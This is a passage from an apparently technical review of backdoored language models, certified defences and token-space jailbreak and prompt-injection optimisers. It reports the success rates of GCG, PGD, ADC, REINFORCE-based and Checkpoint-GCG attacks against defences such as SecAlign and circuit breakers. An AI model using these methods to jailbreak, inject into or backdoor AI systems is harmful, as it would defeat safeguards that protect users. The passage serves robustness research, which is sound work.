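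The first construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures, and a public key checks them. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. A valid signature overrides the normal decision. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even for someone who can read all the weights. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help anyone find new ones. The construction hides the triggers but not the check, which an inspector might notice in the weights. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

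For such a model, the inner maximisation has a high maximum that no efficient search reaches. Training on the inputs the search does find therefore gives the model no example of the failure. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any network so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which would protect the backdoor from later training.

Their second construction also hides the existence of the backdoor. It applies to a method that draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. The company draws the first layer from a different distribution, which contains a secret direction but looks random to every efficient test. Adding this direction to an input flips the classifier's answer. An inspector who has all the weights and the training data still can't tell whether the network is clean. For networks with cosine units, this guarantee depends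 on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For ReLU networks, a version of the construction depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a large, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Both versions apply to networks with one hidden layer. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

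Draguns and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to transformers, the networks behind language models, with backdoors they called unelicitable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes their method as writing the hidden check directly into the weights. Such a check can work like a password system, with a scrambled copy of the trigger stored in the weights. The model scrambles each input and compares the result with the stored copy. A defender with full access can read that copy, but recovering the trigger from it requires inverting a one-way function.

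None of these assumptions was a consequence of ETH, so its refutation does not undermine them. They rule out polynomial-time algorithms, and the new 3-SAT algorithm takes longer than polynomial time. All of them would fail if P = NP, and they could also fail separately. The lattice assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so a fast algorithm for lattices with special structure would not refute it. The signature construction works with any one-way function, so it could remain secure even if the lattice assumption failed.

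### Can training data create a hidden trigger?

These constructions require someone to tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot achieve the same by supplying only poisoned training examples. If training on labelled examples produces a model that distinguishes triggers from other inputs, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training also fails.

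Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule with a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof is of limited use for adversarial training because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which the inner search is supposed to find. A defender who learns the rule that triggers satisfy may also still be unable to produce one. In the signature construction, for example, anyone who reads the public key knows the rule exactly but cannot forge a signature. Later experiments with trained-in triggers test how often a search succeeds without labelled examples.

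### Training on descriptions of inputs

Alignment researchers have worried that a model might develop a similar failure without anyone planting it. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a model that tries to kill everyone if its input contains a solution to a particular 3-SAT formula, and behaves well otherwise. If the trainer cannot solve the formula, adversarial training never produces an input that triggers the failure. But a trainer who saw that rule inside the model could object to it without solving the formula.

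For this reason, Paul Christiano proposed training on descriptions of inputs, and Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is a model that always behaves acceptably, where "acceptable" means good enough as long as average reward is also high. The adversary produces a description, such as "any input that contains a solution to this formula", instead of a complete input. An overseer, probably helped by tools for examining the model's internals, then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour.

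This is a relaxation in the same sense as the convex hull. Every real input is also a very specific description, so if no description leads to unacceptable behaviour, no real input does. It can also produce false alarms, because the formula might have no solution, and then the rule could never fire. Penalising such a rule would probably do little harm, because a model can be useful without it.

The guarantee depends on the overseer's judgement. With the signature backdoor, an overseer who understands the weights could notice the check, describe the triggers as "inputs with a valid signature" and see that they override the normal decision, all without forging a signature. The same approach fails with the random-feature backdoor, because an overseer who efficiently penalised the altered networks and passed the clean ones could tell them apart, which the lattice assumption rules out. The relaxation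 therefore removes the need to construct a failing input, but the overseer must still recognise the failure. For a ReLU network with linear conditions, deciding whether a description covers a failing input is the problem that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete.

How serious this is depends on whether ordinary training produces mechanisms as well hidden as the random-feature backdoor, and the cryptographic results do not show whether it does. The adversary also has to propose every description that matters, and according to the notes, the defenders may be unable to win even the relaxed game. Latent adversarial training is a more practical version that replaces the description with a change to the hidden activations.

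### Erase-and-check

A developer who cannot find every failure may still be able to rule out failures on a limited set of inputs. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called erase-and-check, which uses a separate filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. To defend against a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the method checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has erased 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If an attacker added at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the attack can succeed only if the filter misses that request without the suffix.

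Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 60 tokens long, the method has to check every version with up to 20 tokens erased, which is nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ versions. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real mistakes on overlapping texts are correlated, so the rate would probably be lower, but Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the erase length grew.

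### Randomised smoothing as a knapsack problem

Randomised smoothing checks random variations of a prompt instead of systematic ones. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a detector that scores prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The method makes many noisy copies of the prompt x, averages their scores to get g(x), and flags x if g(x) reaches a threshold τ.

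One kind of noise masks each token independently with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens, there is a probability of β^d that the masks cover all of them, and the noisy copy then contains no trace of the change. This gives the bound

g(altered prompt) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and d = 2 changed tokens, β^d is 0.01, so the bound is above zero only if the original prompt scores more than 0.99. Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.000046. Even a detector that gave every noisy copy of the original a perfect score could then be certified against at most four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ is above τ and 0.1⁵ is below it.

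For other kinds of noise, the bound is the solution to a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items under a limit on weight. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The worst detector consistent with the measured average, g(x), gives high scores to copies that are common for the original prompt and rare for the altered one. The algorithm therefore adds items in order, starting with the lowest ratio of value to weight, until the total weight equals g(x). The total value is then the lowest score the altered prompt could receive.

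Suppose there are three possible copies, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the altered one, and that the original's average score is 0.7. The fractional version of the algorithm, which allows scores between 0 and 1, takes all of the first copy and two thirds of the second, giving a lower bound of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the detector can output only 0 or 1, each copy must be taken whole. Taking the first two then reaches a weight of at least 0.7 with the lowest total probability under the altered prompt, and the bound rises to 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 could therefore be certified only with this 0-1 version, but solving it can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in their experiments.

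No method can improve on these bounds using only g(x). A tighter certificate would need more information about the detector, such as its scores on several related prompts.

### Attacks and certificates on the same defences

Chen and colleagues also attacked the defences directly with I²-GCG, which appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and optimises them against the whole defended system. They tested it on 50 requests and three models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). Four of the defences were deterministic: a filter for improbable text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. With these defences, the models refused none of the attacked requests, except for 2% in one combination of model and defence. When they instead optimised the tokens against an undefended Llama-3-8B, the model still refused 98% to 100% of the requests with each of the four defences in place.

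Small mismatches between the attack and the system could make the system look more robust than it was. Against Llama-3-8B with the text filter, a 100-step version of the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Optimising against the model without its filter reduced that to 8%, and letting the suffix split into different tokens at test time reduced it to 9.3%. Using gradients to choose candidate tokens also reduced it, to 42.7%. A 500-step run succeeded 99.3% of the time.

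The table shows results for three randomised defences. Two mask tokens or replace them with random ones, and the third, SmoothLLM, replaces characters. The certified figures are the average number of changes that can be made anywhere in the request without getting it past the smoothed detector, at 99% confidence for each prompt.

| Model | Refusals under attack: masking | Random tokens | SmoothLLM | Certified changes: masking | Random tokens | SmoothLLM (characters) |
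|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 82% | 62% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 86% | 68% | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 82% | 64% | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The refusal rates are upper bounds on robustness, and Chen and colleagues consider them far too optimistic. A 20-token suffix is long enough to make the detector classify a harmful request as harmless, so they expected true robustness to be low and concluded that the randomness had obstructed the search. Their judge checked only for standard refusal phrases, so it may have misclassified some replies.

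The certificates are lower bounds for the detector alone and use different noise settings, so the difference between the two sets of figures would not measure the search error. The certificates also depend heavily on the very low threshold τ. Raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average certified radius to zero for both kinds of token noise. Chen and colleagues chose the low value by testing harmless prompts from one benchmark, which does not establish how often the detector would reject ordinary requests.

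For attacks on the end of a prompt, the researchers left the first 10 tokens unchanged, added a fixed block of padding and smoothed everything after them. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector was certified against an average of 6.57 replaced tokens when smoothing used masking and 6.41 when it used random tokens. The certificate covers only replacements inside a region of fixed length, so it does not cover a six-token suffix added to an arbitrary prompt.

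Part of the limit comes from language itself. If replacing two words makes a harmful request harmless, a correct detector should change its answer after two replacements. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that the requests could withstand an average of 2.12 token changes before becoming harmless, so the GPT-4o detector's certified radius of 2.02 is close to the most this kind of certificate should allow. When they repeated each request five times to lengthen it, the estimate rose to 14.6, but the Llama-3-8B detector's certified radius reached at most 6.84.

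A certificate for two token changes covers very few of the inputs a user can type. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 15-token request has about 3 × 10⁷⁰ possible replacements of the same length. Only about 3 × 10¹¹ of them, roughly one in 10⁵⁹, differ from it in at most two places. The certificate would not cover a French translation, which would change nearly every token. It also would not cover the same request with "please" added at the start, because it covers replacements and not insertions.

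## Comparisons of token-space attacks at equal compute

Certificates cover so few prompts that developers still have to search for most of a model's failures. Researchers can expose search error in attacks on real tokens by giving several optimisers the same task and compute.

Loss here means the attacker's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reply the attacker wants. A lower loss means a stronger attack.

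### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The usual baseline is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and tries to make the reply open with a phrase of agreement. Each step works as follows:

1. The algorithm writes every suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros for the rest of the vocabulary. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry. This estimates, for each position and each possible token, how much a swap would change the loss.
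2. For each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each consisting of one position and one token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes to get their exact losses.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts the next step from there.

A standard run has 500 steps and tests 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single suffix has almost 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token, more than the whole run tests.

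Small changes to the search can greatly affect an attack's success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, tests token swaps at only one position per step, whereas GCG tests them at all positions. Zou and colleagues ran both methods with the same number of evaluations to see how often each could make a model output 100 exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. GBDA and PEZ, which use continuous optimisation, produced none of the strings on either model.

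### How much the token gradient helps

The gradient describes how the loss changes for a very small movement, and GCG extrapolates it linearly to tokens that may be far away. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Functional Homotopy* that GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice if the loss is linear. The linear estimate is usually good on images, where attackers change each pixel slightly. Swapping one token for another is a much larger change, so the loss can curve up or down between them.

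In the earlier four-token example, the harm score rises to the right of the current token, which is at 0. A linear estimate therefore ranks token 3 first and token −2 last, although token −2 is the most harmful. Exact evaluation would correct the ranking only if token −2 made the shortlist.

Changing one position at a time can also prevent GCG from finding the suffix with the lowest loss. Suppose a suffix has three positions, and each can hold token A or token B. The loss is 2 for AAA, 3 for any suffix with one B, 4 for any suffix with two, and 1 for BBB. GCG moves to the best new candidate even if it is worse than the current suffix, so from AAA it goes to a suffix with one B. The best swap from there leads back to AAA. The search repeats these two moves and never reaches BBB, even if it tests every possible swap at each step.

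Wang and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks tokens. For each of 20 harmful requests, they tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions and ranked the tokens at each position by their true loss. They then scored the overlap between this ranking and the gradient's on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient's ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, while a random order scored about 0.50. The same comparison for images typically gives more than 0.90.

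This test may understate the gradient's value to GCG, which needs only a few good tokens among the 256 on each shortlist. Two random orders share few of their top entries, so a score of 0.50 for a random order suggests that the measure weighted the bottom of the list about as heavily as the top.

Using the gradient to choose token swaps gives attacks a modest benefit that depends on the model. Wang and colleagues compared GCG with a version that picks its swaps at random. A GCG step took 85% longer, so 500 GCG steps took about as long as 925 random ones. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 steps, and random swaps on 37.5% after 1,000. On Llama-3-8B the figures were 44.5% and 47%, so using the gradient did not justify the extra time. In Chen and colleagues' attack on a filtered Llama-3-8B, choosing candidates by gradient halved the success rate.

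Wang and colleagues' functional homotopy method first fine-tunes the model to be less safe, saving many intermediate versions. It then finds a working suffix for a weakened version, where this is easy, and uses that suffix to start the search on a slightly safer version. It repeats this until it reaches the original model. All of its token swaps are random. After 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 99.5% of requests with Llama-2 and 76.5% with Llama-3, compared with 63.5% and 59% for GCG.

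The comparison is not at equal compute, because the step count leaves out the fine-tuning and the failed attempts on intermediate versions. It still shows that working suffixes existed for nearly every request on Llama-2, and that GCG failed to find one for more than a third of those requests.

### Optimisers that relax the problem and return to tokens

An optimiser can give each position a mixture of tokens and adjust the weights gradually instead of swapping whole tokens. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the possible mixtures at each position form a simplex. Rounding a finished mixture to a single token often makes the attack fail, as projection did for embeddings in the earlier tests, so these methods push each mixture towards a single token during the search.

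*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) alternates gradient steps with two corrections. For example, a gradient step might leave three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. The first correction finds the nearest point on the simplex, where weights are non-negative and add up to 1, by subtracting the same amount from each weight and replacing any negative result with zero. Here it subtracts 0.1, giving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The second correction limits how evenly the weight is spread, measured by 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. These weights measure 0.48, and a limit of 0.32 would change them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

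After every step, the algorithm takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text and saves the best text so far. If it makes no progress for a while, it restarts from that text. On one prompt, the corrections reduced the number of tokens under consideration at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, this method, known as PGD, succeeded 87% of the time and GCG 83%. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. They ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them, which helps only when a developer has many prompts to attack. They also tuned PGD's settings over 128 trials and describe no such search for GCG. PGD found good mixtures of tokens much more easily than good real text, and it sometimes needed many steps to improve on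 its best text.

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues, introduces adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation (ADC), which shrinks the mixture at each position as the attack progresses. If the model currently mispredicts m tokens of the target reply, each position may keep about eᵐ tokens. With eleven mispredictions, the limit is almost 60,000 tokens, which is no restriction for a vocabulary of 32,000. With five it is 148, and with one it is two or three. With none, each position keeps a single token, so the mixture has become real text. The method runs 16 random starts in parallel. It also relies on momentum, which carries each update into later ones and helps the search leave local minima. Without momentum, success on Llama-2-7B fell from 96.2% to 4%.

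A standard GCG run takes about 257,000 forward passes, and ADC uses 93% as much compute. On 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, ADC succeeded on 96.2% in an average of 11 minutes, and GCG on 53.8% in 21 minutes. ADC was worse than GCG at the last stage of a search. When the target was an exact harmful string, ADC succeeded on 32.6% of the strings and GCG on 41.3%. A combined version, which runs GCG for 100 more steps from ADC's best result, succeeded on 75.4% with two thirds of GCG's compute.

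The combined version also succeeded on 26.5% of requests to Zephyr-R2D2, a model adversarially trained to resist token-space attacks, while GCG's success rate was zero. Training had stopped GCG from finding suffixes that worked, but many still existed.

Rankings of these methods change from one study to the next. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) optimise embeddings directly, pull them towards the average token embedding and then round them to the nearest tokens. They report that this is two orders of magnitude faster than GCG and succeeds 31.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B, compared with 10% for GCG. In their tests, PGD did worse than GCG on all five models under the stricter of two definitions of success. The studies used different time limits, settings and tests for harmful replies, so these results don't establish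 which optimiser is best.

### Thirty-three methods on random targets

*Claudini* (2026) describes the broadest comparison so far. The researchers implemented 33 published methods and gave each the same budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this is enough for very roughly 290,000 forward passes on the short inputs used, a little more than a standard GCG run requires.

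The task was to make a model output a target sequence of 10 random tokens by choosing a suffix of 15 tokens, with no other prompt. Random targets test the optimiser alone, because no familiar phrase or weakness in safety training can help. The researchers removed jailbreak-specific parts of the methods, such as rewards from an automatic judge.

They then tried to improve on the published methods in two ways. As a control, they tuned the settings of the 25 best methods with Optuna, a standard tuning program, using 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. In the main experiment, they gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of all 33 methods and asked it to write better ones. The agent proposed an algorithm, ran it, read the result and tried again, about 100 times in all. It tested its algorithms first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B.

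The table gives the average loss on targets withheld from both the agent and the tuning program. I-GCG is derived from GCG, and v82 is one of the agent's two best methods by average loss.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
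| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

At equal compute, untuned GCG, PGD and ADC performed equally well on average, despite the advantages reported in the PGD and ADC papers. Results varied widely between models, with ADC the best method on Gemma-2-2B but much worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B. Chacko and colleagues' method, which had been reported as far faster than GCG, came second to last. Tuning GCG's settings brought it level with the best untuned methods, so some published improvements on GCG may be no larger than the gain from tuning it.

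On the Qwen targets used for development, the agent reached a loss of 0.12, less than a tenth of the best tuned method's 1.41. On unseen targets, its loss was about an eighth of the best tuned method's. If the losses are averages per target token, as they appear to be, the model typically gave each correct token in the unseen targets a probability of 76% with the agent's v82 attack and 11% with tuned I-GCG.

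The gain was much smaller across all five models, with an average loss of 1.85 against 2.51. The agent's two best methods did slightly worse than untuned GCG on Llama-2-7B. The comparison also somewhat favored the agent, because it used three of the five models while the tuning program used only Qwen. But the agent's advantage carried over to Llama-3-8B, which neither had used.

The agent found a far better search without a fundamentally new idea. Its best methods combined ADC with a trick from I-GCG that reduces the part of the gradient that passes through certain layers. Both were already in the literature, but nobody had combined them. Most of the agent's versions only changed settings. A second agent, running Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. When the researchers gave the Claude agent only GCG to start from, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

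### The distance from the optimum

The random-target task is easy to solve by putting the target in the suffix with an instruction to repeat it, since the suffix is longer than the target. The researchers knew this, but only one of the four agents they tried, running GPT-5.5, found the solution, and it did so within eight attempts. It started the search from a suffix that already contained the target and reached a loss of 0.04 on unseen Qwen targets. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison and told the agent not to pursue it, because they wanted better optimisers rather than better starting points.

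That excluded result gives an estimate of the search error. A loss cannot fall below zero, so the best possible average on Qwen lies between 0 and about 0.04. Untuned GCG therefore stopped about 7.6 above the optimum, the best tuned method about 2.2 above, and v82 about 0.2 above. *Claudini* reports the shortcut's loss only for Qwen. If repetition works equally well on Llama-2-7B, even the lowest loss any method reached there, 3.05, is far above the optimum.

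These gaps don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because random strings are unusual replies and ordinary English may be easier to elicit. But dozens of methods here missed a solution that a person could describe in one sentence, which shows that agreement among many optimisers is weak evidence that a model is safe. Mądry and colleagues had trusted gradient search on images partly because its random restarts agreed.

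### From random targets to prompt injection

*Claudini* also tested the new optimisers on a realistic task, attacking Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. In each of 50 cases, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the attacker controlled text in the untrusted part of the input, including an optimised 20-token suffix. An attack succeeded if the model printed a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction.

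On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases. The agents' best methods, including v82, succeeded in 100%, although the agents had developed them only on random targets and other models. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the Kimi agent's method succeeded in 92% of cases and the Claude agent's in 84%, both more than any earlier method achieved.

The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of the 50 cases and failed in the other nine, even though a working suffix existed for each. A developer using that method in the inner loop of adversarial training would have counted those nine cases as resisted and had no successful attacks from them to train on. Because v82 succeeded in every case, this test cannot show whether the agents' methods would also miss working suffixes on harder targets.

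The researchers fed the suffixes to the model as token IDs and did not check whether each would produce the same tokens after being converted to text and back. Some token sequences change in that process, so a few of the successful attacks might fail if an attacker typed them. The 100% success rate is therefore firm evidence about the search over token sequences but slightly weaker evidence about attacks an outsider could carry out.

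### When the target phrase appears but the harm does not

In the Meta-SecAlign test, the loss closely matches the goal, because the attack succeeds when the model prints the fixed target word. In a jailbreak, the two can differ. Zou and colleagues optimised for an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting the model to carry on from there. A complete harmful answer would have been too specific a target, because the model might phrase it differently. The first word alone would have been too vague, because a suffix that changed the subject could also make the model begin with "Sure".

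A model that begins with the desired opening often doesn't go on to give a harmful reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which GCG raised the probability of the desired opening above 60% on Gemma-7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they fine-tuned models to produce the opening. The models learned to output that sentence and little else, which the judge did not count as harmful.

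Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with the average harmfulness of the replies that the model actually gives. For an input x, the attacker maximises

E [ R(y) ], with y drawn from the model's replies to x

where R(y) is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model that judges how harmful the reply y is. No one can compute this average over all possible replies, so they estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning:

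sum over i of (Rᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇ log P(yᵢ given x)

Here Rᵢ is the score of the i-th sampled reply and bᵢ is the average score of the other samples. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3, so the search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. If the only sample is the fixed opening, with a score of 1, the formula reduces to the old objective.

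Random samples from a safe model are nearly always refusals, which would give the search nothing to move towards. The attack therefore uses up to four replies at each step: one that starts with the fixed opening, a random one, a greedy one (in which the model always picks the most likely next token), and the most likely harmful reply found so far. On Llama-3-8B, the first two alone gave a success rate of about 35%, no better than ordinary GCG. Adding the harmful reply raised this to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

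The new objective increased GCG's success rate on 200 harmful requests for every model tested, with all other settings unchanged. The rate rose from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 87% on Gemma-7B and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna-7B. PGD gained less on the Llama models, rising from 57% to 69% on Llama-3-8B and from 17% to 22% on Llama-2-7B. Each step takes more compute with the new objective because the model must generate replies and the judge must score them. Geisler and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary GCG for ten times as many steps on Llama-3-8B, and the new attacks still had higher success rates at most running times.

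They also tested which part of GCG benefits from the new objective. Random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the new objective was used only to choose among the candidates. Candidates proposed with the old gradient also worked well when the new objective was used to choose among them. Random swaps were still the weakest way to propose candidates under either objective, which agrees with the small benefit from gradients that Wang and colleagues found on Llama-2.

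The largest change was on a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activations when they start to lead to harmful output. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the new objective on 23%. When the researchers replaced the fixed opening with harmful replies from successful attacks on the undefended model, success rose to 50% on the requests for which they had such replies. Some of the replies broke down into repetition towards the end, but the 2% still overstated the model's robustness because the original objective was failing.

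The new objective depends on the quality of its judge. For GCG, the same judge guided the attack and counted the successes, so the search could in principle have exploited the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in randomly chosen replies, and PGD also improved even though a different judge guided it.

Objective error and search error can vary independently. In *Claudini*'s random-target test, GCG with the REINFORCE objective came third from last, with a loss above 12 on every model. The researchers had replaced the judge with a score for the share of target tokens that the reply matched. A model almost never produces the right random token by chance, so this score probably gave the search no direction.

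## Tests in which a successful input is known to exist

In the random-target comparison, the researchers knew roughly how low the loss could go because repeating the target is an easy solution. Other experiments run the attack over a space known to contain a working input, so every miss is a search error. A success is less informative, since the case may have been easy.

### Cases built by brute force

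Carlini and colleagues used this design in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* because the best text attacks of early 2023 had done badly against a safety-trained chatbot. They used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to search for up to 30 tokens that would make the chatbot Vicuna produce a toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

To find out whether the attacks were too weak, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2, an older model that takes little enough compute to run millions of times. They took a fragment of Wikipedia text, such as "Barack", and placed many different token sequences in front of it. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it may close the bracket instead. The rarest continuation became the target, and the attack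 had to find tokens that produced it when placed before the fragment. The researchers fixed the rarity of the targets at one in a million, so a million random guesses would find a solution about 63% of the time.

ARCA changes one position at a time. It estimates the effect of every possible token there from gradients taken at several random tokens, whereas GCG takes the gradient only at the current token. ARCA then computes the exact score of the most promising candidates and keeps the best (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

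GBDA gives every token a score at each position and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. At each step it adds random noise and turns the results into weights:

weight of token j = exp((aⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / sum over v of exp((aᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here a is the score, g is the noise and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores plus noise of 1.2 and 0.5. At T = 1 their weights are 67% and 33%, and at T = 0.1 they are 99.9% and 0.1%. A low temperature therefore keeps the mixture close to a single real token while still allowing a gradient. After optimisation, GBDA samples real tokens with probabilities computed from the scores.

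The table shows how many cases each attack solved. In the lower rows, the attack could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed in more than two thirds of the cases. Neither attack was designed to control the output when fixed text comes between it and the input, but an attack on a chatbot has to do this because the chat format adds tokens after the user's message.

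The researchers also attacked four open models that accept images. Because pixel values are almost continuous, the researchers could use projected gradient descent, which produced the chosen toxic output every time. These models convert an image into vectors and process them with the text, so the attacks showed that some input vectors cause toxic output. The attacks could not show that any text does the same, because of the possible relaxation gap, but the researchers conjectured that better text optimisers would find such text.

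GCG confirmed this for Vicuna later in 2023. Maloyan and colleagues compare the attacks on a different task, in which the attacker had to make a model output known malicious strings. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matched, GBDA scored 0.056, GCG run from its original code 0.068, ARCA 0.358 and a competition winner's version of GCG 0.987. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, credit much of their team's improvement to tuning, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17, and to a new loss. The usual loss can fall when the search makes an already likely token more likely, so theirs gives more weight to the least likely token in the target, where the output is most likely to go wrong.

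### Checkpoint-GCG

Brute force is too slow for long suffixes on larger models, but a search with extra information can supply the known successful input instead. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes Checkpoint-GCG, a method that uses the checkpoints developers save while training a defence. It first runs GCG on the undefended model, where a working suffix is easy to find, then starts the search on each later checkpoint from the suffix found on the previous one, until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, so a suffix that worked on one usually needs only small changes to work on the next. Functional homotopy uses the same principle but has to create its weaker models by fine-tuning.

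Yang and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. An attack succeeded if the model began its reply with a word that the injected text told it to print. The table gives success rates on 50 cases per model. In the middle column, GCG ran for the same number of steps on each case as Checkpoint-GCG.

| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
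|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, a successful suffix existed but plain GCG missed it in at least 76% of the cases, even with equal steps. The paper is inconsistent about GCG's 500-step result on Llama-3-8B with StruQ, which it gives elsewhere as 42%. SecAlign's developers had reported a GCG success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues measured 6% and traced the difference to code that optimised suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another.

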